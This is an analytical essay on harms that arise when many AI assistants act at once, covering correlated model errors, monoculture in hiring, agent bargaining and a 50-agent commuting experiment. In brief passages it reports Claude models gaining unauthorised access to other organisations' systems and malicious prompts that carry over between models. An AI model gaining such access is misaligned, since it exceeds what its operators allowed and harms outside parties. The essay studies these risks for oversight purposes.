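The Singapore guide comes closest to the population view. IMDA's May revision added a part on systemic and multi-agent risks, including behaviour that "cannot be predicted from testing each agent individually". In one of its examples, pricing agents at different companies watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to collude. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, share little memory and appear in a central register. A company can arrange this only for agents it controls, so these measures don't address collusion between separate companies. IMDA acknowledges that outcomes are harder to foresee once agents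 deal with systems outside the organisation.

It also warns that an agent may overwhelm outside systems with requests, and mentions rate limits as a safeguard. A rate limit would stop one assistant from sending the clinic 600 enquiries a minute, but it would not stop 3,000 assistants from reaching the same total by each sending one every five minutes.

Anthropic's principles concern an agent and the people it works for. One is titled "Securing agents' interactions", but it deals with attackers who trick an agent or exploit its tools. In the 2026 article, Anthropic goes further and argues that no company can make agents secure and reliable alone. With open technical standards, engineers could build a protection into shared infrastructure once instead of patching it "one deployment at a time". This remedy is collective, but the harms Anthropic has in view are still errors and attacks in particular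 products.

NIST's 2023 general framework lists harm to society and to interconnected systems, such as global finance, among the harms an organisation should consider. The new guidance for agents is more concrete but much narrower, with ten voluntary practices meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. By this definition, 3,000 assistants that do what their patients asked have caused no control incident, however long the clinic's waiting list grows. The three agencies do tell operators to give outsiders a way to report trouble, and a clinic could use something similar if operators also accepted complaints about agents that were following instructions.

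Other work at NIST may make interactions between assistants more common. Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the agency wants agents to act securely for their users and interoperate smoothly. Common standards would let Rita's and Robert's assistants negotiate about dinner, and would also make it easier for thousands of assistants to query the same calendar.

### What single checks already achieve

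Companies can check individual deployments now. IMDA describes Dayos, a business software firm that replaced its internal IT help system with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for the mistakes the scheme prevented.

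In another of IMDA's examples, Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helps citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it put personal details into the application that the form did not need. The testers read its reasoning and saw that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it knew, so they could suggest a precise instruction to correct it. Testing this one agent was enough to find the fault, which could otherwise have been repeated in many applications.

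Clinics' reliance on a few models can make them fail together, but it also lets a single correction reach all of them. If a developer halved the error rate of a booking assistant used in 10,000 clinics, 10,000 fewer patients a year would get a wrong booking, and the clinics would not have to do anything.

Failures of single systems have been documented, whereas much of the case for studying aggregate effects still rests on prediction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. NIST, NSA and CISA now recommend restricting agents to a strict list of permitted network destinations wherever possible, which each operator can do for its own agents.

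A check is of little use unless someone has to act on the result, and with a single deployment it is clear who that is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how each bank uses AI in areas such as lending, payments and customer service. Its 16 components include human control, outside suppliers, resilience and independent audit (OCC, 2026). An examiner who finds a weakness knows which bank to take it up with. Even voluntary guidance can gain some of this force. Pillsbury, a law firm, calls NIST's general framework the "lodestar" for many organisations' AI programmes, and thinks NIST's work on agents may influence procurement, checks on suppliers and what regulators expect.

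Critics can object that reviewers end up checking whatever is easy to check, and that a good result then reassures people about dangers nobody looked at. The clinic had six satisfactory answers and no reason to expect trouble. But it could add questions about how many automated enquiries its calendar can handle and how many appointments one patient may hold at a time. Both questions concern a single deployment, and the clinic could have set the limits without governing anyone else's assistant, because it owns the calendar that all the assistants are competing for. A restaurant could not stop the hoarding of tables in the same way, because it cannot see how many bookings a diner holds at other restaurants.

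## The case that markets and institutions will adjust

Some writers doubt that anyone has to assess the combined effects of all assistants. They accept that many assistants in use at once will cause trouble, but they expect the people affected to resolve most of it. Some think assistants will make bargaining so easy that people can settle their conflicts by agreement. Others think new technology spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

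### A late party and twenty neighbours

The bargaining argument goes back to 1960, when the economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle externalities among themselves if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, somebody has to find everyone concerned, agree on terms with them and make sure they keep their word. Economists call the expense of doing this *transaction costs*.

Imagine a host who wants a band to play in the garden from 11 pm to 1 am, and who would pay up to $900 for it. Twenty households live within earshot. The lost sleep costs fourteen of them $10 each, five of them $30 each, and a family with a newborn $160, which makes $450 in all. If the host pays the neighbours some sum between $450 and $900, and they divide it sensibly, everyone is better off than with a silent garden. The deal is worth arranging if

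*B* − *C* > *T*

where *B* is the benefit to the host, *C* the total cost to the neighbours and *T* the transaction cost. If calling on the neighbours and haggling takes $25 worth of time per household, *T* is $500. That is more than the $450 to be gained, so nobody tries. If assistants can do it for 50 cents a household, *T* is $10 and there is $440 to share.

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), imagines AI agents bargaining constantly on people's behalf. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price for diesel trucks that enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, the other agents drop the price to zero. A ban on trucks would treat urgent and frivolous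 trips alike. With bargaining, no one has to forecast the trucks' combined effect, because each price already reflects what a household knows about its own losses.

In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue more cautiously that agents may come to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. Obadia (2026) goes further in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writing that AI "is collapsing" these costs already. Krier thanks Obadia for comments on his essay, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

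### Who holds the right, and who names the price

Bargaining can only start once everybody knows who needs whose permission. The table shows what happens to the party under two laws, leaving out the small cost of the assistants.

| | The band is worth $900 to the host | The band is worth $300 to the host |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbours have a right to quiet** | The host pays them at least $450, and the band plays. | The host will not pay $450, and the street is quiet. |
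| **The host has a right to play** | The neighbours would pay at most $450 to stop the band, so it plays. | The neighbours pay the host at least $300, and the street is quiet. |

Under either law, the band plays only if its playing is worth more than the sleep. The law determines who ends up richer, so Krier calls the choice of starting rights constitutional. He would start with the rights courts have already worked out and leave changes to democratic politics. He also concedes that wealth can change the outcome, since a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute simply because the farmer needs cash now.

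Noise is an easy case for negotiation because most places already have rules about it. But an eighty-year-old who phones a clinic has no recognised claim to a cancelled appointment, so patients whose assistants take it owe no compensation, and making negotiation easier doesn't help someone without a claim to trade.

The bottom right-hand corner of the table also hides a free-rider problem. Twenty households have to raise $300 together, and each would rather the others paid. They value their sleep at $450 in all, so even if all fourteen of the $10 households dropped out, the other six could still cover the $300. A user-aligned assistant would notice this and advise its user to keep the $10. If the other six households reason in the same way, the band plays although everyone would have preferred the deal. Krier expects assistants to overcome this by forming coalitions, and he describes 10,000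 residents' agents joining instantly to name one price to a polluting factory. Assistants can find one another quickly, but each household would still have an incentive to let the others pay.

When the neighbours have the right to quiet, a single household can withhold consent and demand most of the host's gain. To prevent this, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and every member receives the same amount. He argues that a member who exaggerates then gains nothing and may cause the deal to fail.

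Equal payments discourage the twenty neighbours from exaggerating, but the newborn's family needs $160. Paying every household that much would cost $3,200, so a worthwhile party would not take place. If the club settles on $40 each and lets the majority decide, the host pays $800 and nineteen households come out ahead, but the family with the newborn loses $120. Paying each household what it says it needs would cost $450, but everyone would then have a reason to exaggerate. Krier would also make people who regularly name high prices pay a charge based on the price they name. That would discourage bluffing, but a family whose high price is true would pay it too.

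Making negotiation easier therefore solves only part of the problem. The host doesn't know how much the neighbours value their sleep, and an assistant that does know may serve its user best by exaggerating. Krier hopes that agents will accurately represent how strong people's needs are. For that, they would have to be honest even when exaggerating would help their users, or the club would need some way to check their claims.

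Few neighbours would sue to collect $40, so Krier also suggests that the agents put payments into *escrow*, where a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. He still wants courts to back the system, and he accepts that bargaining cannot deal with someone who means to release a pathogen and that the state has to forbid and prevent such acts.

All of this assumes that each assistant is on its user's side. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", such as advertisers and platforms, whose aims an agent may also serve. On the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published Krier's essay, a reader objected that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system. Whether assistants favour the better-off is an empirical question. Krier proposes public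 vouchers so that everyone can have a competent agent.

### Charging at the door

Many markets price externalities without negotiation. Shahidi and colleagues describe pay-per-crawl, a feature from Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites. It lets site owners charge AI agents for visiting, so that the agents pay for the load they cause.

The clinic could also charge for each enquiry. At a tenth of a cent per enquiry, an assistant that checks the calendar every five minutes would cost its patient about 29 cents a day, and one that checks hourly would cost 2.4 cents. Many patients would choose the hourly check, and the clinic could spend the income on answering the telephone. But the patients who least minded paying 29 cents would still have an advantage in getting check-ups, and a clinic may not want to allocate them that way.

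The clinic could also stop rewarding speed. Shahidi and colleagues discuss *deferred acceptance*, a method of matching two sides of a market, such as workers and employers, from ranked lists of preferences. Those who make the proposals cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. Few markets use it, because ranking hundreds of options is tedious, but an assistant could write the list for its user. Each patient's assistant would send the clinic a list of preferred times once, and the clinic would fill the calendar by medical priority, so checking every five minutes would bring no advantage.

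The market adjusts in both examples because somebody redesigns it, and the designer has to consider how all the assistants will respond. This is a population-level assessment, though it covers only one calendar. The restaurants have no shared calendar, but each could require a deposit, which would discourage a diner from holding ten tables.

Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, start from the premise that ordinary bargaining works poorly when people are unsure of the costs or disagree about them. They propose payments based on how far someone's action departs from the market average, at a rate tied to an outcome that everyone can observe. At the clinic, an assistant that checked more than most might pay more as the waiting time grew. People would not have to reveal how much they valued an early appointment, but someone would have to measure and publish the waiting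 time.

Some transaction costs are also useful. One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that the effort a person puts into something can show how much they want it. When an assistant can write a tailored job application in seconds, an employer learns little from receiving one. Shahidi and colleagues warn that widespread use of agents can create collective-action problems like this one. They expect platforms to bring some costs back, for instance by charging for each social media post, but leave open whether people will be better off overall.

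### Slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, trust institutions more than bargains. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. In their sense, a "normal" technology can be important, but its new capabilities change society only after companies have built products on them, people have changed their habits, and organisations have changed how they work. Each step takes time. American factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

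Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having access to AI and using it. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of US adults said they used generative AI, but this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert still called AI a "rounding error" in everyday life in September 2026.

If change is gradual, people can respond to harms as they appear. After the flash crash, for example, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too hard to establish AI's risks before release, so they recommend *resilience*, a system's capacity to take a shock and keep working. A resilient clinic might keep its telephone line, hold back a fifth of its appointments for callers, and have a rule ready to limit automated enquiries. These measures would help whether the trouble came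 from assistants, a flu epidemic or a software fault, so the clinic wouldn't need to predict the cause.

The same reasoning applies to correlated failure. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because many products would then share the same weaknesses. They cite the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. With more competing models, one fault would disable fewer clinics, even if nobody had predicted it.

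Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge aggregate effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that powerful technologies have emergent effects that nobody can predict from the technology alone, and that resilience matters for diffuse harms too. Their original essay lists inequality, pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of social trust among risks that go beyond any particular system. They want governments to monitor how people use AI and where it fails. Gabriel and colleagues ask for much the same, so the two groups disagree mainly over whether to hold back a product because of what a whole population of assistants might do. Narayanan and Kapoor would generally need stronger evidence of harm first.

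They also trust private bargains less than Krier does. They regard many deals between AI companies and news publishers as exploitative, because the publishers are weaker and cannot bargain together, and they suggest compulsory negotiation overseen by a regulator.

### When adoption outruns adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion is mostly about organisations that adopt AI themselves. In the check-up race, it was the clinic's patients who adopted the assistants. A patient can set up a standing request in a minute, and the clinic's forms and staff training do not slow this down. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a similar shortcut for criminals, who can do harm without first going through slow organisational change.

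Suppose 50 patients have such assistants in January and the number doubles every month. By July there are 3,200. If the clinic's software supplier issues one update a year, each January, the clinic waits six months for a remedy. If the number doubles every year, it takes six years to reach 3,200, and the supplier has several chances to respond before then. Now that OpenAI includes its dots in a cheaper plan, the faster pace is possible.

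The history of social media is a problem for the argument that institutions will adjust, as Narayanan and Kapoor recognise. Regulators were slow to act, partly because harm was hard to trace to a product. Harm from cars was easier to trace, since people can usually tell when a brake has failed. Delay at the clinic is more like the social media case, because no single assistant causes it.

Resilience also costs money and needs many public bodies to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on it "underwhelming" and partly blame decades of accumulated procedure. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

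Their 2026 statements keep the main argument but emphasise its conditions more. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" the pattern breaks, for instance through AI that improves itself. The 2025 guide had said that the central argument would survive even self-improvement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announces a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. It describes existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected defence. Institutions that still need this much reform may not be ready for a sudden rise in demand.

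An argument that counts both fast and slow change as normal would be hard to disprove. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. Narayanan and Kapoor do name a danger sign, adoption too rapid for regulators to intervene in time, and say the adoption rate is worth tracking. At the clinic, one would compare when telephone patients began to wait longer with when a remedy took effect. A few bad months followed by a recovery would fit their view, but it would count against them if many institutions were still overwhelmed years later, or if the remedy came only after the telephone line had closed for good.

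Krier's prediction is easier to check in everyday disputes. He expects agents to begin with small matters such as the office thermostat, household chores and shared resources in a block of flats. In these cases the rights are fairly clear, the sums are small and the people know one another. If millions of people have capable assistants and still argue over the thermostat in person, the time and effort of negotiating were probably not what kept them from agreeing.

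## Can a check of one deployment reveal a harm caused by many?

Markets and institutions can adjust only to harms that somebody has noticed, and most of the people who look for harm in assistants examine one deployment at a time. A check of that kind can miss a harm caused by many assistants for five reasons:

1. It measures how often one assistant fails, but not whether others fail at the same moment.
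2. Some of the costs fall on people outside the deployment.
3. Each deployment's share of the harm may be too small to notice.
4. The check takes for granted a level of adoption that may change later.
5. No single party has to answer for the result.

### A thousand assistants that each fail 1% of the time

Suppose 1,000 companies each run an assistant that is down on 1% of days. If their faults are unrelated, about 10 are down on an average day, and 30 or more would be down on the same day about once in 13,000 years. If they share every fault, like the clinics that ran on one model, all 1,000 are down on one day in 100.

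Real cases probably lie in between. In the last column of the table, a shared fault stops every assistant on one day in 1,000, and on the other days each fails independently 0.9% of the time.

| | Unrelated faults | One shared fault | Mostly unrelated, rarely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which a given assistant is down | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Average number down | 10 | 10 | 10 |
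| Number down on a typical day | about 10 | none | about 9 |
| Days with 30 or more down | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

A reviewer who watched one assistant for 1,000 days would see about 10 failures in every column. In the last column, one of those 10 is the day when all the other companies' assistants fail too, but from inside one company that day looks like the other nine.

If the loan company described by Shavit and colleagues runs 1,000 chatbots with unrelated faults, 30 employees are enough to take over from the broken ones on practically any day. If a shared fault stops all the chatbots at once, the company needs 1,000 employees that day. The cause may lie outside the model, since a power cut or an internet outage can stop many systems at once. An attacker could also cause a shared failure, and Shavit and colleagues point to evidence that a malicious prompt that corrupts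 one model often works on others with similar training.

By comparing their records, two reviewers could learn whether their assistants share faults, which neither can work out alone. Over 1,000 days, two assistants with unrelated faults would probably never be down together, while two with only shared faults would be down together about 10 times.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general rule. Let σ² be the variance of one assistant's errors, *N* the number of assistants, and *ρ* the average correlation between the errors of any two (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide). The variance of the group's average error is then

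*ρ*σ² + (1 − *ρ*)σ²/*N*

The second term shrinks as the group grows, because unrelated errors cancel out. The first term does not depend on *N*, so the risk cannot fall below it however large the group gets. A test of a single assistant can measure σ² but not *ρ*.

Bank supervisors know a version of this problem, because a system of individually sound banks can still collapse if they all hold the same bad loans. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, extend the idea to AI agents. They show mathematically that adding more agents on the same model does not lower the floor on risk. They also argue that monitoring cannot remove that floor, so regulators should limit dependence on any one model beforehand. Their argument is strongest for irreversible harm and less convincing for a missed appointment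 or a payment that the bank can recall. The numbers in their mathematical model are illustrative, and they leave its calibration to real data as an open problem.

### When the better algorithm gives the worse result

Reliance on one algorithm can do harm even if the algorithm never breaks down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that hire from the same applicants.

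In a small example with invented numbers, firms hire from a pool in which one applicant is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Each firm ranks the applicants. Then, in random order, each firm hires its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. A firm's own recruiter puts the outstanding applicant first half the time and last the other half. An algorithm that firms can buy puts them first 70% of the time and last otherwise, but it gives every buyer the same ranking. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

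| | Firm B uses its recruiter | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A uses its recruiter** | A 37.5%, B 37.5% | A 32.5%, B 52.5% |
| **Firm A uses the algorithm** | A 52.5%, B 32.5% | A 35%, B 35% |

A and B each do better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both buy it, and the chance that either of them hires the outstanding applicant is 70%. With two recruiters it would have been 75%, because one recruiter sometimes spots the person the other has missed. A reviewer at either firm would compare 70% with 50% and correctly recommend the algorithm for that firm.

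Kleinberg and Raghavan show that under fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt and that will leave them worse off. But the range of accuracy in which this happens can be narrow. In the example, it happens only if the algorithm finds the outstanding applicant between 67% and 75% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival already has the algorithm will keep its recruiter, and above it, two firms with the algorithm do better than two with recruiters.

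The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. How large the loss could be in other models of monoculture remains open.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Models from different suppliers can make similar mistakes, which may limit how well buying from several suppliers keeps *ρ* low. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines this, mainly using answers that two public leaderboards had collected from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the other, the figures were 42% and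 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

A newer test with much stronger models points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into a number of independent judges:

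effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *n* = 3 and *ρ* = 0.56, the three models provide as much evidence as about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/*ρ*, or about 1.8.

When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, using the errors of weaker models as a guide, the correlation among the strong models' errors hardly changed on their main dataset, which suggests that hard questions explain little of it. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent, but the three strong models still had the most accurate majority vote, so a company might reasonably choose them even though their errors are more correlated.

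Forecasting errors are also correlated across models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, which would make these correlations less reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor hope that competition between models will keep one weakness from spreading everywhere. Competition does help if one company's servers fail, since the others keep running, but these measurements suggest it helps less with errors of judgement.

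Shared errors can lead every employer to reject the same job applicant. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) raised this concern about earlier machine-learning systems. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so not all of these rejections were necessarily errors.

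Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, studied where the similarity comes from. They tested ten models from ten developers before and after *post-training*, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each model chose between pairs of invented applicants whose details were based on real labour-market patterns. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time. Post-training raised the excluded share from 5.6% to 17.3%. It also made the models give more weight to qualifications, which any single employer would welcome. The models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

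Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing models in isolation is not enough, and that a single firm can hardly identify the problem. The applicants in their test had no full CVs and each faced only one rival, so the percentages apply to the test and not to the job market.

Uniform decisions also had advantages in Kim and colleagues' simulations. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the top-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with about a sevenfold increase when rankings were random. This smaller benefit from extra applications could protect people without an assistant, since those who have one can apply everywhere at once.

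Whether similarity does harm can also depend on the information the assistants share. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With more AI traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. But when every trader received the same false commentary, claiming the asset was worth 25–30% less than its displayed value, the pricing error in a market of only AI traders rose to five to seven times the baseline. A test of one AI trader with ordinary news would have shown only that it traded well.

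All of this evidence comes from tests and simulations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems "remains limited".

### Fifty commuters and one warning

The assistants in these examples make mistakes. But a group can also do badly when each member's choice looks sensible. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 AI agents commute to the same business district every morning by one of two identical roads. If *n* of the *N* drivers choose a road, the journey on it takes

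20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes

A trip takes about 20 minutes on a nearly empty road, 60 with half the drivers on it and 100 with all of them. Each driver was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, running without extended reasoning. Its prompt gave the rules, the roads it had taken over the previous five days and how long each trip had lasted, and asked it to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information. It then received the day's traffic broadcast, which came in four versions.

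| Broadcast | Average trip, in minutes | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | Almost all changed roads every day, so the jam moved back and forth. |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | They still swung between the roads, but less. |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded | 64 | They divided almost evenly. |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers would probably see it and switch, so that road might become congested | 95 | About 96% used the same road, day after day. |

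The averages follow from the split between the roads. If a share *p* of the drivers takes Route A, the average trip is

*T* = *p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 20 + 80[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

Because *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)², this simplifies to

*T* = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)²

An even split gives the shortest possible average, 60 minutes. If every driver tossed a coin, the average would be 60.8 minutes. With the warning, the typical split was about 97 to 3, which gives an average of about 95 minutes (60 + 160 × 0.47²).

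Suppose Route B is the quiet road. The warned agents expect the others to rush to B, so they stay on A. B remains nearly empty, and the next morning's broadcast recommends it again with the same warning. When 47 agents are on A and three on B, a trip on A takes 95.2 minutes, but any one of the 47 could have switched alone and arrived in 26.4. Hardly any did, although each remembered five slow mornings. Ezaki and colleagues let the ten warned groups continue to day 100, and the pattern continued in all of them.

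When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with plain travel times on day 31, at least 96% of the agents switched to the empty road and jammed it. Over the following days, the average trip fell to about 70 minutes. The warning did help when only some agents received it. In groups of 20 in which the other agents saw only travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes if nobody got the warning, 65 if five agents did and 95 if all 20 did. About 70% of the agents who saw only travel times chose the quieter road, and almost none of the warned ones did, so warning a few agents split the traffic more evenly.

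The warning affected other models in the same direction but less strongly. It lengthened the average trip by about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither settled permanently on one road. GPT-5.4 mini also did better when it reasoned before choosing, with average trips of 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did worse with its default reasoning. It crowded onto one road even when it got the tip without the warning, and its trips averaged 92 minutes.

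Then Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online, put them in groups of 20 and paid them a bonus for short trips. The people averaged 62 minutes with either the travel times or the warning. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning. Some people nearly always took the recommended road and others nearly always avoided it, which may be why the roads stayed balanced. The agents lacked this variety. In the groups Ezaki and colleagues examined, 98 of 100 warned agents took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of the days.

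Another 240 people shared the roads with AI agents. Every driver got the tip with the warning. The people knew that some drivers were AI systems, but not how many.

| AI agents among the 20 drivers | Agents' average trip | People's average trip | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes |

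As the number of agents grew, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, even though they could not tell how many drivers were AI. Their estimates of that share averaged between 63% and 69% whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%. The people's choices kept the group's average trip far below the 96 minutes of the all-agent groups, but if the agents had been real assistants, their users would still have arrived 36 minutes later than the people who chose for themselves.

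The game is much simpler than real driving, with only two roads to choose from. Asking the agents to consider other drivers' reactions may have encouraged the overthinking. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed different AI models, and some of the groups that included people filled up in an order that makes comparisons between them less certain. The experiment is good evidence that a shared message can lead similar agents to make the same bad choice, but weak evidence of how often this will happen on real roads.

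### What a reviewer of one driver would see

Suppose a reviewer has to approve one of these agents before it starts commuting. The agent follows the rules, considers its past trips and explains its choice. When it gets the warning, it stays on Route A because others will probably switch to B, which is a good reason.

To score the choice, the reviewer has to assume what the other 49 drivers do. If 35 of them move to Route B, the recommended road, which is roughly what agents do when they see only travel times, the warned agent shares Route A with 14 others and arrives in 44 minutes. Route B would have taken almost 78, so the agent's choice looks good. But if the other 49 drivers are copies of the agent, they all choose Route A too, and the trip takes about 95 minutes.

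Observing this one agent for longer would not help if the simulated drivers around it stayed the same. Reid and colleagues add that failures caused by interaction often take time to develop and spread, so a question-and-answer test generally can't identify them. They recommend assembling all the agents as they will run in practice and letting them interact over many rounds.

### Half a second each

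A driver who joins 46 others on the road has a trip of 95.2 minutes and adds 80/50, or 1.6 minutes, to each of the others' trips, which is nearly 74 minutes in total. A review of the agent would record its own user's 95 minutes but miss the other 74, which are lost by people who may use a different company's assistant or none at all.

In a larger town, the harm to each person becomes too small to notice or measure, although the total harm is as large as before. If 9,400 of 10,000 drivers take the same road, one more car delays each of the others by about half a second. Nobody would complain about half a second, and no court would award damages for it, but together the delays add up to about 75 minutes.

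### A pass that expires

A product can also pass a small trial and then cause harm when more people use it. When five of the 20 drivers were AI agents, agents and people had equally long trips. A cautious company that tried its product with a few commuters would have seen this result and released it. With 15 agents, the same product's users had trips 20 minutes longer than they would have had with an even split. The company had changed nothing about the agent, and some of the 15 could have come from its competitors.

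Gradual release, which Singapore's guidance recommends, helps only if the company keeps measuring as deployment grows and also counts other companies' agents. New model versions cause a similar problem, since a tester who had approved the bare tip for GPT-5.4 mini would have had to start again with GPT-6 Luna. Shavit and colleagues call correlated failures a "joint function" of the individual system and its constantly changing environment, but a check before release samples that environment only on the day of the test.

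### Who would have to answer for the jam

The broadcaster gave a true tip and a reasonable caution. The model's developer had built a system that considers what other people will do. The company that offered it as a commuting assistant passed on the broadcast, and the users asked for a quick trip. None of them made an obvious mistake, so a reviewer who noticed the jam would not know which of them to ask for a remedy. The broadcaster had the easiest remedy, which was to send the warning to a quarter of the drivers, but a check of the agent doesn't cover the broadcaster.

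Neumann and Singh describe the same difficulty within a single product. Each party typically sees and controls only its own components, and usually nobody can observe every component. With many products, there are more parties and even less shared information.

Laws have a similar gap. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on what happens when many firms use the same or similar ones. In finance, outsourcing rules deal poorly with agents at different firms that settle on similar strategies without any agreement, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Financial regulators have tools for protecting the whole system, but they designed those tools around human failures.

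### What if every copy did the same?

A reviewer who checks only one assistant can still find harms that come from the same error repeated across many deployments, such as a booking assistant occasionally booking the wrong patient. The reviewer can also ask what would happen if every copy of the assistant did the same thing at once.

The loan company can ask whether it could keep lending if all its chatbots stopped tomorrow. It doesn't need to know *ρ* to ask this, because the question assumes the worst case. The company might decide to keep a telephone line and a paper form. Before the first patient's assistant arrived, the clinic's reviewer could have calculated the rate of 600 enquiries a minute.

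Detecting the harm in the road example would have taken a little more work. Since the 50 agents were separate copies of one model, a reviewer could have asked one agent the same question, including the warning, 50 times. If it chose Route A 48 times, the copies would probably crowd onto that route. A developer could also test all 50 agents together. Ezaki and colleagues' main experiment used 118,000 short decisions by a small model, which a large AI company could easily run. They recommend testing populations, trying different messages, and reporting the losses for each kind of participant as well as the average.

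The question has to be about how the agent chooses, not a single choice. If everyone took Route A, every trip would take 100 minutes, but half the drivers have to take it for the roads to balance. Choosing by coin toss passes the test, while always avoiding the recommended road fails it. A developer whose model gives similar answers to millions of people is therefore in effect setting a policy.

This method works only if the reviewer knows what to copy. Fifty agents that got only the tip averaged 64 minutes, and a reviewer would have approved them. One more sentence, written by somebody else, caused the trouble. A reviewer can test several messages, but not every message that a traffic service, shop or newspaper might later send.

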